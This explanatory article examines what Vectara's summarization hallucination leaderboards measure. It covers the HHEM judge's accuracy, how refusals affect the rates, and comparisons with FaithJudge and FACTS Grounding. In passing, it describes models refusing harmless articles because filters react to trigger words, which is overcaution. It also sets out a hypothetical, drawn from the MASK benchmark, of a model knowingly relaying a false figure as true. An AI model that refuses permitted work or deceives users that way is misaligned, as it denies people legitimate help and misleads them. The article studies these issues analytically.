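# What summarization hallucination leaderboards actually measure

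## What do hallucination leaderboards claim to measure?

A summarization hallucination leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain something the source document does not support. The best known belongs to Vectara, a company that sells software that answers questions using a business's own documents. The leaderboard reached a wide audience in February 2025, when the news outlet Semafor reported that R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "makes up answers" at a significantly higher rate than comparable models. Models from OpenAI and Google did best, and R1's rate was more than three times that of DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.

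The test behind that story was narrower than the wording suggests. Vectara gave each model the same short documents, asked it to summarize each one using only the facts in it, and had a second model judge whether the summary kept to its source. R1 failed on 14.3% of the documents, according to Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. Vectara did not ask R1 to answer questions from memory, and the judge compared each summary only with its source document.

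Coverage mostly omitted that detail. Semafor presented the figures as quantifying what early users had noticed, including a Wired writer who had tried the model for a few hours. The New York Times returned to the subject in May 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources*, a blog post relaying the newspaper's reporting, describes Vectara as tracking how often chatbots "veer from the truth" and sets its results beside those from PersonQA and SimpleQA, which ask questions about public figures and general facts and supply no document. OpenAI's model o3 had a "hallucination rate" of 6.8% on Vectara's test, 33% on PersonQA and 51% on SimpleQA. Each test measures something different, but readers can't tell that from the word "hallucination" alone.

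The confusion has persisted beyond the 2025 models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* covers HalluHard, which tests models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and checks whether the sources they cite exist and support their claims. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of HalluHard cases with web search and about 60% without, but these rates can't be compared with summarization scores.

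### Why a vendor tests summaries

A language model given only a question answers from what it learned in training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed an alternative, now called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component first finds relevant passages and the model then receives them along with the question. Their version split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and gave a text generator each question together with the chunks that best matched it. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one in each pair written with retrieval and one without. They judged the version with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

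Companies like RAG because the model can answer from manuals, contracts and policies that it never saw in training. The model mainly has to read these documents instead of recalling facts, and Vectara built its case for the leaderboard on this change. Its 2023 launch post, *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, argues roughly that a RAG system uses the model to condense search results into an answer, which is a form of summarizing. Measuring how accurately a model summarizes should therefore give an estimate of how accurate the whole system will be, provided the search results are accurate.

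The proviso matters because a model that faithfully condenses an outdated page gives an outdated answer, and the leaderboard does not test the search half of the system. But the half it does test also makes errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper written partly by Vectara staff, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out that models given the right passages still add unsupported details, misrepresent what they read, or contradict it. They also explain that Vectara built the leaderboard because many of its customers regarded such errors as a critical problem. For an employee asking about the firm's refund policy, a plausible detail borrowed from refund policies in general may do more harm than a missing one.

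Vectara also had a practical reason to test models on summaries, because everything a judge needs to check a summary is in the document. To mark answers to open questions, a judge needs to know the truth about everything the model might bring up. Vectara argues in the notes to its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (the version that ran from 2023 to 2025, called the "original board" from here on) that outsiders do not know what data each model learned from, and that a judge that could spot any false statement without a reference text would already have solved the hallucination problem.

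This is a good argument for using summaries to measure whether models stick to a text. In the same notes, Vectara makes a much broader claim, that the hallucination rate on summaries is "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". It offered no comparison with any test of truthfulness to support this.

The original RAG paper gives some reason to doubt this. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% correctly even when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, presumably by drawing on what the generator had learned in training. They counted this among the system's advantages. On Vectara's test, filling a gap this way counts as hallucination, so the behavior that made their system more truthful would make it look worse on the leaderboard.

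### What a reasoning model is

R1 is a reasoning model, a type that had only recently become common when Semafor ran its story. Developers train these models to write out a long chain of intermediate thought before answering. According to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), such a chain usually contains hypotheses, calculations, revisions and verifications. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are also reasoning models, but its GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 are not.

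DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started from the base version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. As training went on, the responses grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. The resulting prototype, R1-Zero, wrote poorly and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added further rounds of training, including examples of readable reasoning and, for everyday requests, rewards from models that predict human preferences.

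The rewards for mathematics and code are unrelated to whether a model stays within a supplied document. That fits an explanation Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, gave to Semafor. He said that reasoning ability is not itself the cause, but that training a model hard for one skill can erode others unless the developer takes care to preserve them. This is plausible, but only a guess. Much of the later coverage made the simpler claim that reasoning makes models less truthful, which assumes that the test measures truthfulness.

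### In the source, true, or believed

One can compare a sentence in a summary with three different things: the document, the world, and what the model itself believes.

*Faithfulness* is whether the source document supports everything in the summary. *Factuality* is whether a statement is true, regardless of what the source contains. *Honesty* is whether a model says what it believes and admits what it does not know.

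*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, so long as it answers related questions consistently. The model lies if, on another occasion, it states something that differs from this belief and intends its audience to accept the statement as true. Whether the belief is correct is a separate matter, which the paper calls accuracy. Detecting a lie therefore requires questioning the model at least twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that might tempt it to lie. Vectara's test involves only one summary and does not elicit the model's belief.

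Faithfulness, truth and honesty are separate properties. Suppose a passage claims that water has a smell. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful but false. If the summary instead corrects the claim and says that water has no smell, it is true but unfaithful, and a leaderboard that works as intended will count it as a hallucination. The model need not be dishonest in either case. In the first, it is reporting what the document says without vouching for it, and in the second, it is probably stating what it believes.

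Vectara can reply that a summary implicitly claims that its contents are in the document, and the correction makes that claim false. Someone who wanted to know what the passage said about water would be misinformed. This reply seems right, and it is why faithfulness is worth measuring, but the summary still serves a reader who wanted to know about water itself.

The leaderboard's own documents include less contrived examples. One gives the name of a television show, *Weekly Idol*, and its two hosts, and little else. R1 called it a South Korean show. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* acknowledges that this is true but appears nowhere in the text. Another document is a single sentence about Veeru Devgan, an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. Google's PaLM Chat expanded it into a paragraph that said he was the father of Anil Devgan, who is his brother, and credited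 him with a film that someone else directed. These additions are unfaithful and false. The paragraph also correctly names the actor Ajay Devgn as his son, so a single summary can contain both true and false unsupported claims.

PaLM Chat's summary doesn't show whether the model was dishonest about the Devgan family. Its training may have left it believing that the two men were father and son, in which case it made an honest mistake. Or it might have given the right answer if asked directly. That would make the error odder, but still not a lie unless the model meant to mislead.

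A model can also lie while staying faithful to its source. Ren and colleagues use the 2020 US poverty rate, 11.4%, as a test fact. A model might state this figure when asked neutrally. Its user might then hand it a press release with a much lower figure and ask for a short version to publish as fact. If the model knowingly passes on the false figure as true, the summary may be a lie by their definition, yet it would get a perfect score for faithfulness. A model can also be honest but wrong if it sincerely reports a mistaken belief.

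Vectara's descriptions of its leaderboard have not consistently distinguished faithfulness from factuality. In a January 2024 guide on Hugging Face (2024), a site for sharing models, its staff defined hallucinated text as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which, apart from "nonsensical", is about faithfulness. When the company replaced the original board in late 2025 with a larger and harder one (the "current board"), it described hallucinating as generating "factually incorrect information", which is about factuality. Both boards compared summaries with their sources, but readers could understandably think the current one measures factuality.

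### Two doubts about the score

Even if we read the hallucination rate only as a measure of faithfulness, not truthfulness, it could still mislead us in two ways that are directly relevant to R1.

The score counts true additions and false claims equally. Adding the words "South Korean" is enough to make a summary count as hallucinated, and so is crediting a film to the wrong director. Vectara gives an example of a sentence with both kinds of addition, from PaLM's summary of a short news item about plants that police found in "an elaborate grow house". PaLM called the plants cannabis, which almost any reader would have assumed, and valued them at £100,000, which it had no basis for. The hallucination rate doesn't show which kind of addition a model mostly makes. If R1's failures are mostly like the cannabis detail, "makes up answers" is a poor description of them, although a customer who needs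 strict adherence to the text could still reasonably choose another model. If they are mostly like the £100,000 figure, the headlines were about right.

The other doubt is that the score penalizes long or inferential writing. The judge passes or fails a summary as a whole, so each added sentence is another chance to fail. At the launch in 2023, Vectara noted that PaLM Chat, which had by far the worst rate, was also very verbose and often added information. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since the plain version of PaLM wrote the shortest summaries in that first table and still did worse than every model except PaLM Chat. The current board's instructions include "Do not infer", so a model breaks the rules if it states a correct conclusion drawn from the document, but not if it copies a few of the source's sentences. The published table would not show the difference, because it has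 no column for how useful or complete a summary is.

Reasoning models may be especially affected by this, since their developers train them to infer what a text leaves unstated. To that extent, the gap between R1 and its rivals would be a metric artifact, a difference in scores caused by how the measurement works, not by the property people think it measures.

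## How is a summary turned into a hallucination rate?

The model being tested writes one summary of each document. Vectara then passes the document and the summary to its judge model, HHEM, which scores the summary from 0 (the document does not support it at all) to 1 (the document fully supports it). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

Models sometimes decline to summarize a document, and Vectara leaves those cases out. Write $A$ for the set of documents that a model did summarize and $s_d$ for HHEM's score on document $d$. Then

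$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{number of documents in } A \text{ with } s_d < 0.5}{\text{number of documents in } A}$$

The answer rate, which Vectara publishes next to it, is the size of $A$ divided by the total number of documents.

The cut at 0.5 throws away most of the information in the score, since 0.49 and 0.01 both become a fail. The rate also doesn't reflect how much of a summary is wrong. Suppose two models each write 1,000 summaries. One adds a single unsupported adjective to 50 of them, the other invents ten facts in each of 50, and the rest are accurate. If the judge fails all of the flawed summaries, both models have a hallucination rate of 5%. A rate of 5% therefore means that the judge failed one summary in 20, not that 5% of what the model wrote is made up.

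### What kind of judge HHEM is

HHEM is a small classifier that comes from research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text (the "hypothesis") follows from another (the "premise"). Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were training models to check summaries for consistency with their sources, which can be done by treating the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

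For the first version, Vectara trained a language model with 184 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to classify summaries as consistent or inconsistent. According to Vectara's Hugging Face listing, the base model was Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3, and the datasets used included two standard entailment collections (SNLI and MultiNLI) and two that pair claims with evidence for or against them (FEVER and VitaminC).

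A later version, HHEM-2.1-Open, uses Google's Flan-T5 as its base. It places each pair of texts in a template that begins "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" It does not write a reply. It has one output for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent", and the value of the second is the score. Vectara gives some examples in the documentation:

| Source | Statement to check | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
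|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | 0.01 | hallucinated |
| I am in California | I am in United States. | 0.65 | consistent |
| I am in United States | I am in California. | 0.13 | hallucinated |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | 0.05 | hallucinated |

HHEM rejects the true statement about Paris, as Vectara intends. Anyone in California is certainly in the United States, but the California example passes with a score of only 0.65. The score is therefore not the fraction of a summary that is correct.

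In *HHEM 2.1*, a post announcing that version of HHEM, Vectara argues that asking a large language model whether a summary is faithful is slow and expensive, that one language model grading another creates an "echo chamber", and that a provider's update can change the verdicts. HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card to check a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a rival method that relies on GPT-4 could take 35 seconds. Speed matters to a company that scores every answer its customers receive. However, HHEM returns only a number, so anyone who wants to know which words made a summary fail has to compare it with the source.

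### Which HHEM judged which board

The name HHEM covers several models, and they can disagree. In one of Vectara's examples, the source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* without mentioning who made it, and the summary names a director and two writers. HHEM-1.0 gave this summary 0.98, a clear pass, but HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

Anyone could download HHEM-1.0, the model that scored summaries when the board launched in November 2023. It could process only 512 tokens, or roughly 390 words at the conversion rate used in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hand-checked summaries from the original board. A quarter of the board's documents were longer than 424 words, so HHEM-1.0 could not have processed them whole. HHEM-2.0 removed the limit in April 2024. HHEM-2.1 followed later that year as a commercial model and a free one, HHEM-2.1-Open. The current board uses HHEM-2.3,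 which is available only through Vectara's service.

It is less clear which form of HHEM-2.1 judged the original board, and so produced R1's 14.3%. Vectara says in the board's notes, last updated in August 2025, that it was the commercial model, and mentions the open one as a variant. But Tamber and colleagues, most of them current or former Vectara staff, wrote in May 2025 that the board relied on HHEM-2.1-Open. Their account is slightly supported by a change to the board's evaluation code on Hugging Face, which Vectara labeled "update for HF HHEM2.1". "HF" presumably stands for Hugging Face, and the open model is the one hosted there.

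The commercial model still seems somewhat more likely, because Vectara kept the notes alongside the table and they explicitly distinguish the two models. Vectara published the summaries, so an outsider could probably settle the matter by running HHEM-2.1-Open on R1's and checking whether 14.3% of them fail.

### Two boards with different documents and instructions

| | Original board (2023–2025) | Current board (since late 2025) |
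|---|---|---|
| Documents | about 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | median of about 217 words | 50 to about 24,000 words |
| Content | mostly news, some Wikipedia | technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education, business |
| Judge | HHEM-1.0, then a form of HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
| Limit on summary length | "concise" | 20% of the document |
| Documents public? | yes | no |

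According to the notes to the original board, its documents came primarily from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Tamber and colleagues also list the BBC and Wikipedia as sources, and say that a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer, which leaves very little to condense. Bao and colleagues report that the documents came from existing datasets for entailment, fact-checking and summarization, and that some were designed to mislead models. For example, some mix facts about two unrelated people who share a profession, to test whether a model confuses them. While preparing their own collection, Bao and colleagues also found passages that contradicted themselves or contained stray captions and advertisements. R1's 14.3% is its failure rate on this mixture, and there is no reason to expect the same rate on a company's contracts or manuals.

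Vectara replaced the board because too many models had similar scores at the top. The new articles are longer, and about half are what the company calls high complexity. Its example of a simple article is a journalist's account of living with panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a manual on how a processor's pins determine the way it starts up. Hallucination rates rose, as intended. GPT-5's rate on the original board was 1.4% at its "high" reasoning setting and 4.9% at "minimal", but it exceeds 10% on the current board. The best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%.

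Vectara changed the documents, the instructions and the judge at once, so the two boards' rates are not comparable and are not evidence that GPT-5 got worse. The totals also do not show how much each change contributed to the difference.

The instructions changed more than Vectara's phrase "differs slightly" implies. The original prompt described the model as a chatbot answering questions from data, required it to stick to the passage, and called for a concise summary "covering the core pieces of information described". The current prompt omits the coverage requirement. It includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge", forbids any preamble, calls for the same tone as the passage, and caps the summary at 20% of the passage's length. That cap would have allowed 43 words for the median document on the original leaderboard, where most models' summaries averaged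 between 60 and 100 words.

However, HHEM compares the summary with the document and never receives these rules. A summary that runs to 30% of the document's length breaks the cap but isn't penalized if its contents are supported. A sound inference may well pass too, despite the ban, because a judge trained on entailment should accept whatever follows from the text, as it did with California and the United States. The rules presumably still affect scores indirectly, by making models write shorter and more literal summaries.

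Outsiders can check much less of the current leaderboard than of the original. Vectara posted the original documents on Hugging Face and also published the prompt and the models' summaries. It still publishes the prompt, but it keeps the current documents private to prevent developers from fitting their models to the test. This is sensible, but it means nobody else can check the documents for traps or garbled passages.

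People can't download HHEM-2.3, but they can send it their own texts through Vectara's service. The open model is a poor substitute. When Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compared the two on news summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least twice the share of hallucinations. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells HHEM and one of its models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was fifth on the original board in August 2025. This isn't evidence of anything improper, but it makes independent checks more valuable.

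### What refusals and luck do to the numbers

Kimi-K2-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was sixth on that August 2025 table with a hallucination rate of 1.1%. Its answer rate was 89.5%. On 1,000 documents, this means that it summarized about 895, failed on about 10 of those, and declined the other 105. If we count the refusals as failures, its rate becomes

$$\frac{10 + 105}{1000} = 11.5\%$$

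which is about level with Llama 2 7B, a model that Vectara had already tested in 2023. GPT-4o answered every document, so its rate stays at 1.5% either way.

Neither figure for Kimi is fully right. A refusal is not a fabrication, and a company worried about invented details may prefer a model that declines to one that guesses. Vectara also attributes refusals on the original board to content filters reacting to trigger words in harmless articles, and such refusals are poor evidence of how well a model summarizes. But a tool that skips one document in ten is less useful than one that doesn't. The 11.5% is best understood as a ceiling, the rate Kimi would have had if it had attempted every document it declined and hallucinated on all of them. If it had summarized them all without hallucinating, its rate would have been 1.0%. We can't place the model within this range from the hallucination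 rate alone, which is why Vectara publishes the answer rate too. When it launched the current board, it left models with answer rates below 95% out of its chart of the top 25.

In 2023, Vectara computed every model's rate only on documents that all the models had summarized, so that no model could gain by skipping hard ones. The August 2025 notes still describe this method and put the number of shared documents at 831, but the rates in the table cannot all have come from 831 documents. The table lists Mockingbird-2-Echo at 0.9%, whereas seven failures out of 831 would round to 0.8% and eight to 1.0%. GPT-4o's 1.5% is impossible for the same reason. Most likely, Vectara had switched to grading each model on whichever documents that model had summarized, as it does on the current board, and never updated the description. If so, it graded Kimi and GPT-4o on somewhat different sets of documents.

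Vectara's prompt for the current leaderboard gives models an exact sentence to use when they refuse: "I am unable to summarize this text." The original leaderboard counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, according to Tamber and colleagues. The new sentence has seven words, so Vectara presumably detects refusals differently now.

Chance also affects the scores, because a different thousand documents would have given slightly different rates. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ documents, the usual 95% margin of error is

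$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For R1's 14.3% on 1,000 documents, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points, giving a range from roughly 12% to 16.5%. V3's rate was 3.9%, with a margin of 1.2 points, so luck in the choice of documents does not explain the gap between them. It could explain much of the order at the top of the original board, where fifteen models had rates between 0.6% and 1.5%. Second-placed Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.7%, and GPT-4o, in fifteenth place, have overlapping ranges. (Comparisons between two models are probably a little more precise than this suggests, since both summarize largely the same documents.)

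The current board is larger, so its margin of error is smaller, at about 0.7 points for a rate of 10% on 7,700 documents. But a larger sample only reduces the error that comes from chance. If HHEM consistently scores a certain kind of summary wrongly, adding documents won't correct that.

### How FACTS Grounding does it

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test for which Google's researchers made different choices. It has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a human-written request to summarize it, answer a question about it or rewrite it. Large language models judge the responses. The original version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model's score was the average of the three judges' results.

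Like Vectara's boards, FACTS Grounding fails a whole response for one unsupported claim, but its judges also check whether the response does what the user asked. Suppose someone asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and a model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document fully supports this reply, so it would pass a test of faithfulness alone. FACTS Grounding disqualifies it and counts it as inaccurate if all three judges agree that it doesn't address the request. A refusal like Kimi's would presumably be disqualified too. According to Jacovi and colleagues, disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

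The researchers used several judges because language models tend to favor their own writing. They measured an average advantage of 3.23% when a judge rated its own responses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version that keeps the prompts but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

Using several judges also shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge. On the public prompts, before any disqualifications, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69.2% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPT-4o accepted only 50.1% of them. Vectara's boards report the verdicts of a single judge, so their tables would not show a disagreement of this size.

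## How often is the judge right?

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels of which summaries are faithful. *Sensitivity* is the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if 95% of the summaries are faithful, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. That judge has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

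### HHEM against human labels

Tamber and colleagues ran HHEM-2.1-Open and several other judges on four collections of human-labeled summaries. These are the balanced accuracies when each judge assessed a whole summary at once, as HHEM does for the leaderboard:

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
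| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

HHEM-2.1-Open, the smallest model in the test with 110 million parameters, did better on average than some much larger ones. GPT-4o and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a specialized checker with 7 billion parameters, both beat it on all four collections.

HHEM did best on AggreFact, whose summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT and are least like the models it now judges. It did worse on RAGTruth, whose summaries come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, even though Vectara had used a separate portion of RAGTruth to train it. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination detection, argues that such a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, which would mean that HHEM has no single accuracy figure.

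The type of error matters as much as the total. According to Vectara's documentation, HHEM-2.1-Open has a sensitivity of only 31.9% on the RAGTruth summaries, meaning it missed about two out of three unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy of 64.4% implies a specificity of about 97%, so it rarely failed a faithful summary. On AggreFact, its sensitivity was 68.5% and its specificity, calculated the same way, was about 85%, so it caught far more unfaithful summaries but also failed more faithful ones.

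HHEM-2.3, which judges the current board, appears to be much better. In Vectara's own comparison, its sensitivity on RAGTruth summaries was at least 75.8% at every document length, while the open model's never exceeded 37.7%. On TofuEval's meeting summaries, HHEM-2.3 had a balanced accuracy of 77.9% for shorter documents and 86.0% for those over 4,608 characters, or roughly 800 words. But the current board includes documents of about 24,000 words, and good results on meeting transcripts are weak evidence of accuracy on documents that long.

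### Why the FaithBench result is unfair to HHEM

The low balanced accuracy of 52.6% mostly reflects how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries for FaithBench. They wanted hard cases, since paying experts to label obvious hallucinations would teach them little. They ran five judges, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, on summaries from the original board. An article qualified only if the judges disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. After they removed garbled passages, 75 articles and 750 summaries remained.

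Suppose three of the five judges pass a summary and two fail it. At least two judges must be wrong, so the group's accuracy on that summary cannot exceed 60%. Choosing many summaries that split the judges pushes their average accuracy toward 50%, however accurate they are on other summaries. This effect doesn't apply to judges that weren't used in the selection, such as o3-mini.

On these hard cases, HHEM's balanced accuracy and F1 score (another accuracy measure that Tamber and colleagues report) together imply that it treated nearly every summary as faithful, catching only about 8% of the unfaithful ones and passing about 97% of the faithful ones. The commercial version of HHEM-2.1 was not much better. Bao and colleagues, who combined the labels slightly differently, measured a balanced accuracy of 55.3% for it and 52.0% for the open version. Whichever version judged the original leaderboard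 probably missed most hallucinations of this subtler kind.

Tamber and colleagues had Llama 3.3 split each summary into separate claims and gave HHEM one claim at a time, which raised its balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%. But the same procedure lowered its score on TofuEval from 69.4% to 60.9%.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues proposed a different judge, FaithJudge, which relies on human labels for the same article. It works as follows:

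1. People read summaries of an article by several models. They mark each hallucinated passage, link it to the relevant part of the article where there is one, and label it as unwanted, benign or questionable.
2. A large language model receives these annotated summaries as examples. The researchers settled on OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting.
3. The same model then receives a new summary of that article and decides whether it is faithful.

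The examples show the judge what tends to go wrong with this particular article. A poster on FaithJudge describes a news story about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The story calls the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", but a summary by the model Grok-3 left out "reportedly". The summary also said that the plant had moved from the city of Xiamen, but the authorities had only planned to build it there. FaithJudge failed the summary and named both errors, whereas HHEM would have returned only a number.

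To test FaithJudge on FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues gave it nine annotated summaries of an article and had it judge the tenth. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81.3%) and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones (86.7%), for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Without those examples, o3-mini's best result was 68.8%. These figures exclude summaries that people labeled benign or questionable. In a similar test that counted those summaries as unfaithful, balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

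FaithJudge's main drawback is that people must first annotate several summaries of every article. It therefore can't check a company's live answers, and using it for the current board would require annotations for 7,731 documents. FaithJudge's own leaderboard uses 511 sources, all from FaithBench and RAGTruth.

The judge also missed 74 of the 396 unfaithful summaries, and Tamber and colleagues note that it tends to flag too few. Giving it more examples made it catch more, with only a small loss of specificity. But whether a judge with these error rates reports too few hallucinations overall depends on how common they are.

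### What judge errors do to a hallucination rate

Let $t$ be the true share of a model's summaries that are unfaithful. A judge's fails consist of the unfaithful summaries it catches and the faithful ones it fails by mistake:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times t + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-t)$$

About 66% of the summaries in the FaithBench test were unfaithful, but FaithJudge flagged only 58%. The same judge may overcount on easier articles. If only 10% of the summaries were unfaithful and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag about 20%, because the faithful summaries it wrongly flagged would outnumber the unfaithful ones it missed.

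Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the comparison between models:

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-\text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times t$$

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, the observed hallucination rate rises linearly with the true rate. The order of the models is then correct, apart from chance, as long as the judge's balanced accuracy is above 50%, but the differences between them shrink. With HHEM-2.1-Open's figures on RAGTruth, they are multiplied by about 0.29, so a true gap of ten percentage points would look like a gap of about three. Such a uniform error can't have created the gap between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and would if anything have made it look smaller.

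A judge error that varies with a model's style is more worrying than one that is the same for every model. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 10%, and the judge has a specificity of 95% for both. If one model's style makes its hallucinations harder to spot, the judge might have a sensitivity of 70% for that model and 90% for the other. The observed rates would then be 11.5% and 13.5%, although the models are equally faithful.

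Differences in specificity can distort the observed rates more than differences in sensitivity, because most summaries are faithful. If the true rate is still 10% and the sensitivity is 80% for both models, but the specificity is 98% for one and 90% for the other, the observed rates are 9.8% and 17%.

Some evidence suggests that HHEM's specificity does vary. The best rate on the original board in August 2025 was 0.6%. If HHEM had wrongly failed 3% of faithful summaries there, as the open version did on RAGTruth, no model could have had a rate much below 3%. Its false alarm rate on the top model's summaries must have been far lower. This may be because the board's documents are easier, or because that model's writing is easier for HHEM to verify. Only the second explanation would distort the ranking, and we can't tell from the published rates which is right.

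Tamber and colleagues provide a small test of how much the choice of judge matters. They used three models as judges within FaithJudge and had each one grade 511 responses from each of the same three models. The numbers are responses that the judge marked as hallucinated:

| Responses by | o3-mini as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
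| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

o3-mini's hallucination count more than triples between the most lenient judge and the strictest. But Llama 4 Maverick comes last under every judge, and the only change in the ranking is between the top two models, where the difference is two responses. We would expect roughly this pattern if the judges' errors were uniform across models, though three models are too few to rule out errors that vary by model.

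*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) suggests that disagreements between judges can cancel out in the overall total but still affect comparisons between systems. It used HHEM-2.1-Open and another entailment model to check 9,226 claims against their cited sources. HHEM accepted 52.1% of the claims and the other model accepted 51.2%, yet they disagreed about a quarter of them. For two setups that obtained their sources differently, the acceptance rates were 3.8 percentage points apart with HHEM but only 0.1 apart with the other model. The comparison has no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

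### Does HHEM rank models as people do?

The most direct test of a leaderboard is whether it puts models in the right order. Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of the ten models in FaithBench, which form 45 pairs. Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard ordered 16 pairs differently from the human labels, and FaithJudge ordered six differently. A random ranking would get about 22 pairs wrong on average, so on this evidence Vectara's ranking was only somewhat better than chance.

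The comparison favors FaithJudge, which was guided by human annotations of the same articles. The human ranking is also based on 75 deliberately difficult articles, while the leaderboard's ranking is based on about 1,000 mostly easier documents. A model could do well on one set and be mediocre on the other even if the judge made no mistakes.

Chance probably accounts for some inversions too. With 75 summaries per model, a human-labeled rate of 70% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In the original FaithBench results, the four best models had rates between 61% and 69% when all types of hallucination counted, so the human labels don't reliably rank them either.

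The board's poor result is odd, because Bao and colleagues had reported that its ranking "generally" aligned well with the human one. Their table supports this, since the board inverts only five of the 45 pairs when all types of hallucination count. The later paper uses the same ten models and the same annotated summaries but does not explain why the number of inverted pairs rose to 16.

One difference is that Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label any annotator had chosen, while Tamber and colleagues required a majority. Under the first rule, 575 of the 750 summaries contained some kind of hallucination, and under the second, 547 did. The difference of 28 summaries, or about three per model, could swap a few closely ranked models, but it seems too small to produce eleven more inversions.

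More likely, the two papers used different versions of the board's ranking. Vectara updated the board regularly. According to a copy from April 2025, its rankings came from HHEM-2.1, and an archived board was based on HHEM-1.0. Comparing dated copies should settle which versions the papers used. Until then, the figure of 16 is a reason to distrust small differences in rank, but it is weak evidence about how well HHEM orders models in general.

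### How reliable are the human labels?

All of these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct. FaithBench had eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, and two or three labeled each summary. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for the choice between faithful and unwanted. When they added a third category for borderline cases, it fell to 0.679 or 0.582, depending on how they grouped the labels.

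Those figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was as low as 0. Discussion presumably helped them notice errors they had overlooked, but it also means that the final labels are not independent. Tamber and colleagues also found some plainly mistaken labels, so some of FaithJudge's apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes.

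Annotators may also apply a more lenient rule than the leaderboard does. Officially, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give a single verdict on a summary often accept it if most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence separately in four collections of human-labeled summaries, then compared the human verdicts with the minimum sentence score, which follows the official rule, and with the average.

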